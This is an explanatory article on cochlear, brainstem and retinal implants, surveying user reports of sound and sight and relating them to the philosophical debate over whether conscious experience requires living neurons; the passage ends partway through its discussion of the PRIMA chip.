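# What sensory implants and partial brain prostheses show about whether experience depends on living neurons

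## What does it mean to say that experience depends on its substrate?

A neuroprosthesis is a device that takes over or bypasses a lost function of the nervous system by exchanging signals with it. Some read signals from the brain, letting a paralysed person steer a robotic arm or turn intended speech into text. Others send signals in. A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical pulses inside the ear, and a retinal implant does much the same with light at the back of the eye. Electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can produce spots of light or feelings of pressure without light reaching the eye or anything touching the skin. A few experimental devices replace a connection within the brain. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) review these devices in *Advances in neuroprostheses* and judge that most current ones interact with the nervous system too crudely to replicate natural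 perception.

People with sensory implants report conscious sensations that begin with an artificial signal, so the devices are relevant to an old dispute. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that experience needs living neurons, or something very like them. Others think that any system with the right organization would have the same experience, whatever it is made of. "Experience" here means consciousness as the philosopher Thomas Nagel described it in 1974. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. Seeing red and having a headache are experiences. A single conscious sensation, such as one spot of light, is called a percept.

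### Function and material

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) use the heart to explain what a function is. A heart pumps blood, and a plastic or titanium pump that does the same job also counts as a heart. The substrate of a process is the physical material and mechanism that carry it out, such as muscle in a natural heart, or metal and a motor in an artificial one. The realizer is the physical process that makes up the activity, which in the natural heart is the squeezing of the muscle. A realizer differs from a cause such as adrenaline, which makes the heart beat faster but is not part of the pumping.

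The two hearts share a functional organization, which is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, described without saying what the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) defines it exactly in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* by specifying a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which states follow from one another. The rule for component *i* has the form *sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))*, where *s* is a component's state and *x* is the input from outside. A further rule determines the system's output from the states of its components. A crude specification of a heart might list a chamber that is either tight or slack and two valves that are either open or shut, with a rule that the outlet valve opens when the chamber tightens. A physical system realizes the organization if it can be divided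 into parts whose causal relations match these rules.

A system has many functional organizations because one can describe it coarsely or finely. Chalmers says that, at a very coarse grain, a brain is probably a system of two components, its hemispheres. For him, the grain that matters is fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough for brains. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at that grain and are in corresponding states at the time. He requires corresponding states because a sleeping twin might share a person's organization without sharing their experiences.

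Substrate independence is the claim that any substrate with the right organization would have the same experience. Substrate dependence is the claim that experience needs particular physical features of its substrate, beyond the pattern of causal relations among its parts. Pumping blood is substrate-independent, since a titanium pump can do it. But the upper chambers of a natural heart also release a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete salt, and a titanium pump does not. Whether the two hearts do the same thing therefore depends on how much the description includes. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) makes this point about brains, arguing that functional similarity comes in degrees. If some process takes a millisecond longer in an artificial copy, the copy works slightly differently, and he argues that the question of how exact the timing must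 be in a "perfect" duplicate is ill-posed.

### Two positions

Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computations is enough for experience. Like other functionalists, they identify a mental state by its role, so that pain, for instance, is whatever state results from bodily damage and causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. They add that the relevant roles are computational, so neurons and silicon could both fill them, though some materials cannot carry out the computation. Chandaria and colleagues identify three claims on which the view rests: the brain's relevant activity is computable in principle, hardware that someone could actually build can run the computation, and running it preserves whatever organization mental states depend on. Chalmers defends the closely related principle that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has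 the same kind of experiences. The philosopher Ned Block objected to functionalism by imagining the population of China organized like a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that the crowd would have a mind of its own. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. To support his principle, he imagines silicon chips replacing a person's neurons one at a time while the person's behaviour stays the same.

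Biological naturalism is the view that experience depends on properties of living or biological systems. John Searle, who introduced the term, meant that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states but cannot be reduced to them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be carbon-based, and he does not appeal to a special life force. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth argues that brains have no such clean division between software and hardware, because each neuron's signalling depends on the chemistry that keeps the cell alive, so what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is. He also warns against confusing a simulation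 with the thing it simulates. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that models a rainstorm, and one cannot be sure that a model of a brain would be conscious without assuming that computation is enough for consciousness.

Some views fall between these positions. Seth uses "substrate flexibility" for the idea that some non-biological materials, though not necessarily all, could support conscious states. Godfrey-Smith thinks that biological properties of nervous systems probably matter, but that an artificial candidate for consciousness might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block on his podcast *Mindscape*, describes Block's present view similarly. On this view, how a system computes matters as well as what it computes, but different chemical reactions that did the same sort of physiology would still count.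 A keynote speaker at ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues instead that role and realizer cannot be separated in living, conscious beings, so the choice between them is a false one.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two versions of biological naturalism. On the first, a chip could process information exactly as neurons do and still lack experience, because the material itself matters. This is substrate dependence in the strict sense. On the second, no chip could process information as neurons do. Someone who holds the second view can agree with a functionalist about what experience requires and disagree only about what silicon can achieve. A device that fails to preserve an experience might therefore fail because it is made of the wrong material or because it does not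 do everything the neurons did.

### From receptor to cortex

To see where the devices fit, we need to follow the route a sensory signal takes. It starts with receptor cells, which turn a physical event into a change of voltage. In hearing, these are the hair cells of the cochlea, a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear. Sound moves the fluid, which bends tiny bristles on the hair cells, and this lets electrically charged particles into the cells. In sight, the receptors are the rods and cones of the retina, which respond to light. In touch, nerve endings in the skin respond to pressure, stretch or vibration.

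Nerves carry the signal toward the brain. Hair cells pass it directly to the neurons of the auditory nerve. The retina processes the signal further before it leaves the eye. Rods and cones signal to bipolar cells, which signal to ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Other retinal cells compare neighbouring points, so many ganglion cells respond more to contrast than to brightness itself. In touch, a single nerve cell can reach from a fingertip to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

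Signals from the sensory nerves pass through relay stations on their way to the cortex. The auditory nerve ends in the cochlear nucleus of the brainstem, and several further stations combine the signals from the two ears before they reach the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain. Most fibres of the optic nerve run straight to the thalamus. Touch signals pass through one station in the brainstem and then the thalamus. These stations also filter the signals they receive, and the thalamus receives many fibres back from the cortex.

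From the thalamus the signal reaches the primary sensory cortex, which lies at the back of the head for sight, at the side for hearing, and in a strip running down from the crown for touch. Each area is laid out as a map, so neighbouring points of the retina correspond to neighbouring points of the primary visual cortex, neighbouring pitches sit side by side in the auditory cortex, and the touch cortex has a region for each part of the body. He and colleagues note that touch prostheses rely on this correspondence, because current at one spot produces a sensation at the matching place on the body. The primary areas feed later areas, which respond to more complicated things, such as faces, spoken words or the form of an object in the hand, and which also send signals back. Neuroscientists call the smallest set of neural activity sufficient for a given experience its neural correlate of consciousness.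 Most of them look for it in the cortex and its connections with the thalamus, but they disagree about whether it includes the primary areas.

### How a current makes a neuron fire

Neurons signal over any distance by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that run along a neuron's fibre. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep sodium outside and potassium inside, and at rest the inside sits about 70 millivolts below the outside. When input from other cells raises the inside by some 15 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and let sodium in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Within about a millisecond, the inside becomes positive, then drops back as the sodium channels close and potassium flows out. Each stretch of fibre sets off the next, so the spike does not shrink as it travels. At the far end it releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, that makes the next cell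 more or less likely to fire. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so the strength of a touch or a sound is conveyed by how many spikes occur, when, and in which cells. In hair cells, rods, cones and most bipolar cells, the voltage instead rises and falls by degrees, and the cells release more or less neurotransmitter accordingly.

An electrode can trigger a spike from outside a neuron. Stimulators commonly begin with a short negative pulse, which makes the fluid around a nearby fibre more negative and so reduces the voltage difference across the membrane. If the difference shrinks enough, sodium channels open and the neuron fires. A positive pulse then recovers the charge, which can corrode the electrode and injure tissue if left behind. The current only brings the membrane to threshold, and the spike then runs on the sodium and potassium differences that the cell's own pumps have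 built up. When the target is a bipolar cell, the current shifts its voltage, and the cell passes the change on through its usual chemical synapses.

Electrical stimulation is an imprecise way to activate a neuron. The current needed to fire a cell grows roughly with the square of its distance from the electrode, and shorter pulses need more current. Nerve fibres usually respond more readily than cell bodies, so an electrode may fire a neuron whose cell body is some distance away. Many neurons near the tip fire together, in step with the pulse, whereas natural input would have excited some, silenced others and spread their spikes over time. Researchers call the method intracortical microstimulation when they use small currents and place the electrodes inside the cortex.

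### Where devices enter

The table lists the main entry points. Retinal implants take up two rows because He and colleagues distinguish devices on the inner surface of the retina, which mainly stimulate ganglion cells, from devices under the receptor layer, which can drive the bipolar cells. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the side of the brain, to form lasting memories of events, but it is not part of a sensory route. Experimental devices there record from one of its fields, CA3, and stimulate the next, CA1.

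| Place of entry | Cells the device bypasses | Cells still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlea | Hair cells | Auditory nerve, brainstem stations, thalamus, auditory cortex |
| Auditory brainstem | Hair cells, auditory nerve | Cochlear nucleus, later stations, thalamus, auditory cortex |
| Retina, under the receptor layer | Rods and cones | Bipolar cells, ganglion cells, thalamus, visual cortex |
| Retina, inner surface | Rods and cones, for the most part also bipolar cells | Ganglion cells, thalamus, visual cortex |
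| Visual cortex | Retina, optic nerve, thalamic relay | Visual cortex around the electrodes and the areas connected with it |
| Touch cortex | Nerve endings in the skin, spinal pathway, brainstem and thalamic relays | Touch cortex around the electrodes and the areas connected with it |
| Hippocampus | Some or all of the connections from CA3 to CA1 | Neurons of both fields and the rest of the brain |

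Some writers already treat such devices as evidence about substrates. Klatzmann and Doerig cite a blind patient who reported simple visual percepts when researchers stimulated the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles sight. They present the case as a rudimentary step towards brains with artificial parts. The strength of this evidence depends on what the electrodes did. A device may deliver a signal to tissue that then does everything the experience requires, or it may take over some of that tissue's own work. The experience may also stay the same, change, or disappear while the patient still reports it. The question is therefore whether anything non-biological has ever replaced something that makes up an experience while preserving the experience.

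## What do people hear through cochlear and brainstem implants?

A cochlear implant takes the place of missing or damaged hair cells. The user wears a sound processor on the head, and a surgeon threads a thin strip of electrodes, called an array, into the cochlea. Many users come to follow speech without lip-reading, but that doesn't show what the speech sounds like to them. Researchers have investigated this with questionnaires and, more recently, by working with people who have an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other.

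### From microphone to nerve

The processor's microphone picks up sound, and filters divide it into frequency bands. In devices from the Austrian company MED-EL, the bands run from 70 to 8,500 Hz by default. The processor estimates the energy in each band from moment to moment, and the implant sends brief two-phase pulses to that band's own electrode, with stronger pulses when the band has more energy. The pulses fire nearby cells of the spiral ganglion, a row of nerve cells that winds along the cochlea and whose fibres form the auditory nerve. Enough of these cells usually survive the loss of the hair cells for the method to work.

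The position of each electrode matters because a healthy cochlea sorts sound by pitch, with high frequencies near its entrance and low ones near its far end, the apex. The hiss of an "s" has most of its energy at high frequencies, so it produces strong pulses near the entrance, while the "oo" in "moon" produces them deeper in. The nerve therefore carries a rough version of the pattern that hair cells would have given it.

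Cochlear implant arrays have 12 to 22 electrodes, depending on the maker, while a healthy ear has about 3,500 hair cells driving the nerve. According to *Conversations in Cochlear Implantation*, implants cover about 200 to 8,500 Hz, against 20 to 20,000 Hz for normal hearing, and each electrode excites a broad stretch of the cochlea, so neighbouring bands blur together. Dorman, Natale and Stohl (2026), in *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants*, put the frequency resolution of electrical hearing at about ten times poorer than normal and add that users can tell apart fewer steps of loudness. *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation* reports that the smallest change in pitch listeners could notice, as a proportion of the starting pitch, was 24 times larger with electrical stimulation than with sound, and that this was probably the best case.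 Implants also poorly reproduce the fine timing of healthy nerve fibres, which fire in step with the sound wave at low pitches, though some MED-EL processors are designed to convey part of it.

Pitch also tends to shift upward, because the array usually stops short of the cochlea's apex. Dorman and colleagues estimate that the deepest electrode of a 28 mm array lies, on average, beside nerve cells that would normally serve 410 Hz. For a 16.5 mm Advanced Bionics array, the average is 728 Hz. Low sounds therefore excite cells that the brain associates with higher sounds. This also affects voices, because the resonances of a speaker's throat and mouth, called formants, indicate the speaker's size as well as the vowel. If a man's formants arrive at the places where a woman's or a child's normally would, his voice may sound cartoonish.

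Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023), in *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, measured this shift by asking 12 people with one implanted and one normal ear to find the tone that matched the pitch of individual electrodes. The band assigned to the deepest electrode was centred on about 250 Hz, but participants matched that electrode to tones between 455 and 807 Hz, although all had used the device for at least a year. When the researchers reassigned the bands to fit these matches, average word recognition in noise rose from 61% to 71% within two weeks. Most participants called the new sound more natural, and some no longer heard two different voices in their two ears when one person spoke. The researchers had recruited people who were unhappy with their implant's sound, so the mismatch may be smaller in other users. The study had no control group.

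### The Hanover questionnaire

At the German Hearing Center in Hanover, 255 users filled in a questionnaire that offered 25 adjectives for the sound of their implant. Advanced Bionics made the devices of 89 users, the Australian company Cochlear those of 86, and MED-EL those of 80. Users marked the words that described the sound soon after the device was first switched on, and the words that described it at the time of the survey, on average four to eight years later. Dorman and colleagues report how often users chose each word. The table gives a selection, with ranges across the three makers.

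| Description | Soon after activation (%) | Years later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 19–20 | 65–67 |
| Computer-like | 31–37 | 13–14 |
| Treble-y | 28–35 | 7–13 |
| Metallic | 23–34 | 6–12 |
| Mickey Mouse-like | 21–34 | 3–8 |
| Distorted | 12–21 | 1–6 |
| Muffled | 8–9 | 3–13 |
| Full | 1–6 | 19–27 |
| Rich | 1–2 | 8–20 |
| Warm | 0–3 | 10–19 |

The researchers took five of the adjectives, such as "shrill" and "metallic", as signs of a high-pitched sound. Early on, 72% of Cochlear users and 66% of Advanced Bionics users chose at least one of these, compared with 46% of MED-EL users, whose electrode arrays reached deeper into the cochlea. Years later the share had fallen to about 30%, and it no longer differed by manufacturer.

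Users who called the sound "clear" may still have heard distortion, since a cartoon voice can be clear. About two thirds eventually heard clear sound, but only about a third chose "clear" and no word that indicated distortion (36% for Advanced Bionics, 29% for Cochlear and 42% for MED-EL). Users also described the first weeks from memory, and those who liked the present sound may have remembered the early sound as worse than it was. A questionnaire cannot correct for this or show whether users mean the same thing by "clear" as a person with normal hearing would.

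### Matching one ear to the other

People who are deaf in only one ear can compare the implant directly with normal hearing. Dorman's group developed a matching procedure in which an experimenter plays a clean sentence to the implant through a cable, then an altered version to the hearing ear through an earphone. The listener says what is still wrong, perhaps that the voice should sound duller or higher, and the experimenter adjusts the altered version and plays both again. When the two sound very close, or there is nothing left to adjust, the listener rates their similarity on a scale where 10 means a complete match.

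Dorman's group first tried vocoders, which had long been used to simulate implants. A vocoder divides speech into bands, measures the energy in each and uses it to control the loudness of a band of noise or a pure tone, much like the first steps of implant processing. According to *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, people with normal hearing who listen through a vocoder with fewer than eight bands understand speech about as well as implant users do. But when the group asked eight people with one implanted ear to rate how closely vocoders matched the sound of their implant, the average was 1.7 out of 10 for the noise version and 2.9 for the tone version. One listener gave high marks to vocoders with four and six bands.

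A possible reason is that a single electrode sounds like something between noise and a pure tone. *The Sound Sensation of Apical Electric Stimulation in Cochlear Implant Recipients* compared steady stimulation of the deepest electrode with a range of sounds in five users, who generally found the stimulation closest to a complex sound of intermediate bandwidth. Vocoders also replace the natural buzz of the voice. Dorman and colleagues think a close match needs a good approximation of that buzz as the throat and mouth shape it.

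Altered natural speech worked much better than the vocoders. The first participant with one normal ear had begun to lose hearing in the other at five and received an implant at ten. She said the implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door or with a hand over their mouth. She rejected the vocoders at once and chose ordinary speech with everything below 400 Hz and above 1,000 Hz removed, plus a slight swirling effect. The researchers later added controls for the pitch and melody of the voice, the formants, a metallic ring, and "smear", which blurs the peaks in the sound's spectrum.

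*Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten of 30 people with MED-EL implants used these tools to reach a close match, which they rated 9.5 or higher. Five had narrowed the speech to a band between 600 and 1,630 Hz wide, and four of those had also added at least moderate smear, which makes a voice sound muffled. Another four kept a much wider band and needed little or no smear, so they heard a relatively clean voice. All ten had the same length of array and similar processing, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Even when the best match was a narrow band, the electrodes could cover a wide range of pitch. One person whose best match ran only from 400 to 1,000 Hz matched individual electrodes to tones from 110 to 3,575 Hz.

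Muffling may come partly from the processing, which engineers could correct. Eighteen MED-EL implant users rated a man's voice 5.9 for muffling on a scale from 0 to 10. When Dorman and colleagues amplified the middle frequencies by 18.5 decibels at 3 kHz, the rating fell to 2.1, and three listeners heard no muffling. The researchers have not yet tested the change in a processor that people wear every day.

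Six people with the shorter Advanced Bionics array chose different alterations. After an average of three years' use, five still raised the formants, by 100 to 500 Hz, and four raised the pitch of the voice. One had described the implant's sound as "clear", "lush", "rich" and "normal", but the match this person rated 9.8 had a voice 80 Hz too high, a melody flattened to a quarter of its normal range, heavy smear, a metallic ring and nothing below 400 Hz. Dorman and colleagues suggest that experienced users still hear the distortions but notice them less as the sound becomes familiar. On this account, both the questionnaire and the match are accurate, because the questionnaire reflects what stands out in everyday listening and the match includes features that users notice only when they compare the sound with normal hearing.

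Insertion depth does not fully determine how high voices sound. In one person with a very short insertion, the implant sent the band centred on 291 Hz to nerve cells that normally respond to 1,357 Hz. That person's match, rated 9.0, raised the voice by only 15 Hz. The brain may have adapted to the shift, though another user with a shallow array said voices had never sounded too high, even at first. Such users may judge pitch mainly by the pulse rate.

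Dorman's group tested how well a rating of 9.5 indicates a close match, using two people with normal hearing in both ears. The researchers secretly altered the speech played to one ear, and the listener tried to match it in the other. Nine matches were rated 9.5 or higher, and the researchers judged most of them close to the altered speech. This task was easier than the one the implant users had, because the hidden alterations were made with the same set of tools as the matches. Electrical hearing may have qualities that no sound played to a normal ear can reproduce, and perfect scores were rare. One professional sound engineer reached 10 with music software, partly by adding a constant low drone at 174 Hz, which other listeners might not know how to ask for.

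Stohl, an author of the questionnaire study, the 2024 matching study and the 2026 review, works at MED-EL's research laboratory in North Carolina. The finding that deeper arrays sound less high-pitched favours MED-EL commercially, because it sells long arrays. Independent support comes from Tóth and colleagues, who found the upward shift with Cochlear devices. Dorman's group also tested the finding within the same people. Switching off the deepest electrodes in five MED-EL users moved their matches upward, and adding a simulated deeper electrode for two Advanced Bionics users moved theirs down by about 100 Hz.

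### Music

Music heard through an implant is harder to imitate than speech. Dennison, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech*, tested 11 MED-EL users, eight with normal hearing in the other ear and three with a hearing aid in it. Most chose familiar songs, and the experimenters altered the sound live with commercial studio software to resemble what participants heard through the implant. Speech matches averaged 9.3 and music matches 6.7. Music ratings ranged from 9.5 for a listener who matched John Denver and Ed Sheeran to 0 for one whose implant sound the software could not imitate at all. That listener also would not rate some speech matches highly because the simulated voice, though close in quality, was too easy to understand. Several participants heard melodies as a monotone. Dennison, the lead author, works for MED-EL,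 and according to the paper, participants may have adjusted their ratings to please the experimenter.

Some musical relations survive through an implant. In *Pleasantness Ratings for Harmonic Intervals With Acoustic and Electric Hearing*, Spitzer, Landsberger and colleagues (2019) played pairs of piano notes to 11 people with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other, using devices from all three makers. Through the implant, they found every interval less pleasant and the differences between intervals smaller. On average, the intervals that sounded harsh to the normal ear also sounded harsher through the implant, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of ratings. The link was much weaker in individuals, and the correlation was significant for only three of the 11. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that the harshness comes from roughness in the pulses when two notes interfere,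 since the implant cannot convey the harmonic detail that a normal ear would use.

### Hearing without the auditory nerve

An auditory brainstem implant bypasses both the hair cells and the hearing nerve. Its processor works much like that of a cochlear implant, but the electrodes sit on a small paddle that a surgeon places against the cochlear nucleus. Most recipients have neurofibromatosis type 2, an inherited disease in which tumours grow on the hearing nerves of both ears. Surgeons often place the implant during an operation to remove a tumour. Other recipients were born without a hearing nerve, or need the implant because bone has filled the cochlea or an injury has destroyed the connection to the brain. William House and William Hitselberger developed the device in the 1970s, and the first patient received one in 1979.

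*Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation Including Successful Open Set Speech Perception* (Bennion, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 consecutive patients in San Diego, 15 of whom had neurofibromatosis type 2. All of them became aware of sound, so hearing does not require a working auditory nerve, though the rest of the pathway was still in place. Users of such implants notice doors, telephones and approaching cars. One woman quoted by AudiologyOnline was delighted to hear her cat and running water. Fourteen of the 16 San Diego patients could lip-read better with the device. Six had stopped using it, and all six still had hearing in the other ear.

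Speech is much harder to understand through a brainstem implant than through a cochlear implant. Seven of the San Diego patients took a test of single words and got 8% right by sound alone and 26% when they could also see the speaker. Dorman and colleagues cite an average of 52% on the same type of test in a sample of about 500 cochlear implant users. One San Diego patient, a 34-year-old man with an implant on each side of the brainstem, did far better than the rest. After six months he understood 92% of test sentences by sound alone. Voices that had a "squealing" quality at first had come to sound more normal.

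Comparisons between the two devices are imperfect because tumours and surgery may damage the cochlear nucleus. *Neurofibromatosis 2* describes four patients, of whom the three with brainstem implants did better than the one with a cochlear implant, but it notes that the wider literature favours the cochlear implant when the nerve still works. According to *Effect of Pulse Rate and Polarity on the Sensitivity of Auditory Brainstem*, many cochlear implant users can tell every electrode from its neighbour by pitch, whereas the electrodes of a brainstem implant typically produce only three or four distinguishable pitches. Some brainstem implant contacts may not reach the hearing cells. *Measurements of the local evoked potential from the cochlear nucleus in patients* (Gärtner, Lenarz and Büchner, 2021) reports a response from the nucleus at only 65% of 191 contacts in 16 patients in Hanover.

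Current that misses the nucleus can reach other nerves and centres in the brainstem and cause sensations other than sound. When clinicians first switch on the device, they therefore raise the current gradually, monitor the patient's heart, and leave out any electrode that causes such sensations. Two of the San Diego patients had lasting side effects: one became dizzy after wearing the processor for a long time, and the other had uncomfortable feelings in the left arm. A third had already given up an earlier implant because it produced mostly non-auditory sensations. The same kind of pulse can cause a sound or a feeling in an arm, depending on which cells it excites.

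### Deafness acquired late and deafness from birth

Almost all user reports about sound quality come from people who once heard normally. They can call a voice metallic or natural because they remember other voices or still hear them through the other ear. A long period of deafness seems to limit what they gain. In the pitch study by Tóth and colleagues, two participants who had been deaf in the implanted ear for 20 and 49 years understood speech poorly through it and noticed almost no change when the researchers corrected the pitch.

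People born deaf in both ears have no earlier hearing to compare with the implant, and they cannot use the matching procedure, which needs an ear that hears normally. Researchers can instead measure how well they recognize sounds and words. *Ten-year follow-up of auditory brainstem implants* (Veronese, Cambiaghi and colleagues, 2023) covers 24 recipients in Verona. All but one of the 16 adults had been born with hearing, while all but one of the eight children had been diagnosed with severe or profound deafness before their first birthday, in most cases because the cochlea or its nerve had not formed properly. After ten years, four of the seven children whom the researchers could still test understood words and sentences without lip-reading or a list of choices, compared with only two of the 15 remaining adults.

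The children did this with fewer working electrodes on average than the adults, so a good result does not depend on having heard before. Veronese and colleagues suggest two explanations: no tumour had damaged the children's cochlear nucleus, and young brains adapt more easily. The one adult born deaf received her implant at 25. After ten years she could pick the right word from three choices but had not reached the four children's level of open speech.

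## What do people see through retinal implants and light-sensitive gene therapy?

Like cochlear implants, retinal devices stimulate the surviving nerve cells behind receptor cells that have died. But the retina has several kinds of cell between its receptors and the optic nerve, so what a person sees depends on which of these the device stimulates.

### Which cells survive

The retina is a thin sheet at the back of the eye, with the rods and cones on its outer side, away from the incoming light. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* (Shah, Pathuri and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest into four layers. The first contains the bipolar cells, and the horizontal and amacrine cells that compare signals from neighbouring points. In the second, these cells connect with the ganglion cells. The third contains the bodies of the ganglion cells, and the fourth contains their fibres, which run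 across the inner surface of the retina to the optic nerve.

Retinitis pigmentosa is an inherited disease that kills the rods and then the cones, usually from the edge of the retina towards the centre. *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts* (Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues, 2019) cites figures showing that roughly 95% of rods and cones, 20% of bipolar cells and 70% of ganglion cells have degenerated by the last stage. *Rhodopsin-associated retinal dystrophy*, a review of one form of the disease, describes the remaining bipolar and ganglion cells as intact in structure and function, which is too optimistic for this stage. The surviving cells also change their connections, so a retinal implant has to work through a depleted and partly rewired circuit.

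Age-related macular degeneration affects the macula, the central part of the retina that people use for reading and recognizing faces. In geographic atrophy, an advanced form that more than five million people have, the rods and cones in the macula die and leave a blind patch in the middle of the visual field. Many inner retinal cells survive, as does the optic nerve. Sight around the patch also remains, so a useful device has to restore central vision without disturbing the vision around it.

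The table compares two implants and two gene therapies that surgeons and engineers have tried on these two kinds of damaged retina.

| Treatment | Disease | Surviving cells it drives | Equipment outside the eye | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II | Retinitis pigmentosa | Mainly ganglion cells and their fibres | Camera glasses and a processor | Discontinued in 2019 |
| PRIMA | Geographic atrophy | Mainly bipolar cells | Glasses with a camera and infrared projector, and a processor | Approved for sale in Europe |
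| GS030 | Retinitis pigmentosa | Ganglion cells | Light-projecting goggles | Early trials |
| MCO-010 | Retinitis pigmentosa | Bipolar cells | None | Under review in the United States |

Retinal implants and light-sensitive gene therapy both need a working optic nerve. People who have lost theirs, for instance through glaucoma, need a device that stimulates the visual pathway beyond the optic nerve.

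### Argus II

Second Sight, a Californian company, made Argus II for people with advanced retinitis pigmentosa. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, a portable unit converts the picture into electrical pulses, and a wireless link sends them to 60 platinum electrodes on the inner surface of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the device in 2013, and about 400 people worldwide received one. It helped users locate objects and detect movement, and helped some of them read letters. The best recorded acuity was 20/1260, which means the user had to stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal sight could read at 1,260 feet.

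Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* that some groups still benefited after five years. They also cite a long-term study in which all ten participants had stopped using the device, after an average of 3.3 years, mainly because it performed poorly, gave unsatisfactory vision and required a lot of concentration. The platform ended in 2019 for financial reasons, leaving users unsure about support and late complications.

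Beyeler and colleagues stimulated single electrodes in four blind users, three with Argus II and one with an earlier 16-electrode version. They stimulated each electrode five times, in random order, and asked users to trace the phosphene, the patch of light they saw. The phosphenes were light grey, white or yellowish, and few were dots. In 400 drawings, users traced ovals, wedges and curved or straight lines. One woman drew only thin lines. Engineers had often assumed that each electrode would produce one small dot of light, so that a grid of electrodes could draw a picture.

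Inaccurate drawing does not explain these shapes. For all four users, lines drawn for the same electrode pointed in more similar directions than lines drawn for different electrodes. Users also felt shapes cut from felt and drew them, with errors about as large as in the phosphene drawings.

The streaks appear because an electrode on the retina's inner surface can stimulate both the ganglion cells beneath it and fibres passing by from cells further out. A spike started in one of these fibres travels back to the cell body and forward to the brain, and the person sees light at the place in the visual field that the distant cell normally serves. The fibres in a bundle come from cells at different distances from the electrode, so stimulating many of them produces a row of such places, which looks like a streak along the bundle's path.

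To check this explanation, Beyeler and colleagues fitted a map of nerve-fibre paths, which other researchers had traced in photographs of 55 human eyes, to each user's retina. In their model, sensitivity to the current falls off exponentially with distance, at different rates along and across the fibre. The user with the longest reach along the fibres had distance constants of 1,420 micrometres along the fibre, or about 5 degrees of the visual field, and 437 micrometres across it. The woman who drew only thin lines had constants of 1,414 and 144 micrometres.

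The researchers fitted each model to all but one of a user's electrodes, then predicted the drawings for the one left out. The fibre model was more accurate than the scoreboard model for all four users, often with about a tenth of the error. It explained the angles of individual streaks less well. The fibre map accounted for between 39% and 57% of the variation in streak direction in three users, but only 2% in the woman who drew thin lines, although even her streaks followed the fibres more closely than chance would predict. The researchers could not measure each electrode's distance from the retina, which probably also affects the shape users see.

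A spike in a given fibre makes the person see light at the place its cell normally serves, whether light or an electric current triggered it. The shape of a phosphene therefore depends more on the person's own wiring than on the shape of the electrode. Cochlear implant users hear pitch shifted upward for a similar reason.

An electrode also excites cells in combinations that light would not. ON ganglion cells respond when light increases, and OFF ganglion cells respond when it decreases. An Argus II electrode is 200 micrometres wide, enough to cover hundreds of rods and cones, so it drives ON and OFF cells together. Beyeler and colleagues say that researchers still know little about how later stages of the visual system combine these signals into a conscious percept.

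This makes it hard to build pictures out of phosphenes. In *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception*, Hou, Nanduri and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,548 drawings by three Argus II users and reported that when two electrodes fire at once, the stimulation of passing fibres affects how the two percepts add up. Earlier work had shown that the percepts from single electrodes often do not predict the percept from several. Users who can recognize letters take more than 40 seconds to do so.

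### A chip under the retina

PRIMA is a silicon chip, 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, that a surgeon slides under the retina where the rods and cones have died. Glasses with a camera project the processed image onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the surviving rods and cones cannot detect. The chip has 378 pixels, each 100 micrometres wide. Each pixel works like a tiny solar panel, converting the light into a pulse of current that stimulates nearby bipolar cells. The light supplies both the power and the picture, so no wire passes through the eye.

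PRIMA should keep some of the retina's own processing and avoid streaks, because the bipolar cells pass the signal on to the ganglion cells in the usual way. The evidence that it keeps this processing comes mainly from rats. Beyeler and colleagues caution that current from under the retina can also fire ganglion cells directly, as experiments on animal tissue have shown. The chip moves with the eye, so users can scan a scene by moving their eyes, whereas Argus II users had to turn their heads to move the camera.

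According to Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*, PRIMA users see smooth, continuous white lines, although the electrical pattern that reaches their bipolar cells is pixelated. The researchers do not know where in the visual pathway the smoothing happens. They suggest that it results from eye movements combined with perceptual completion, the tendency to see features that fit a familiar pattern even where the signal lacks them. The streaks that Argus II users see also differ from their device's output.

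The chip's users see in shades of white and can tell apart up to seven levels of contrast. The chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of four fingers at arm's length. Three patients who looked at faces called them "cloud white" or "completely blurred". They could partly see the outline of the face, the hair and the nose, and one could also make out the hairstyle, the direction of the face and some of the eyes and lips.

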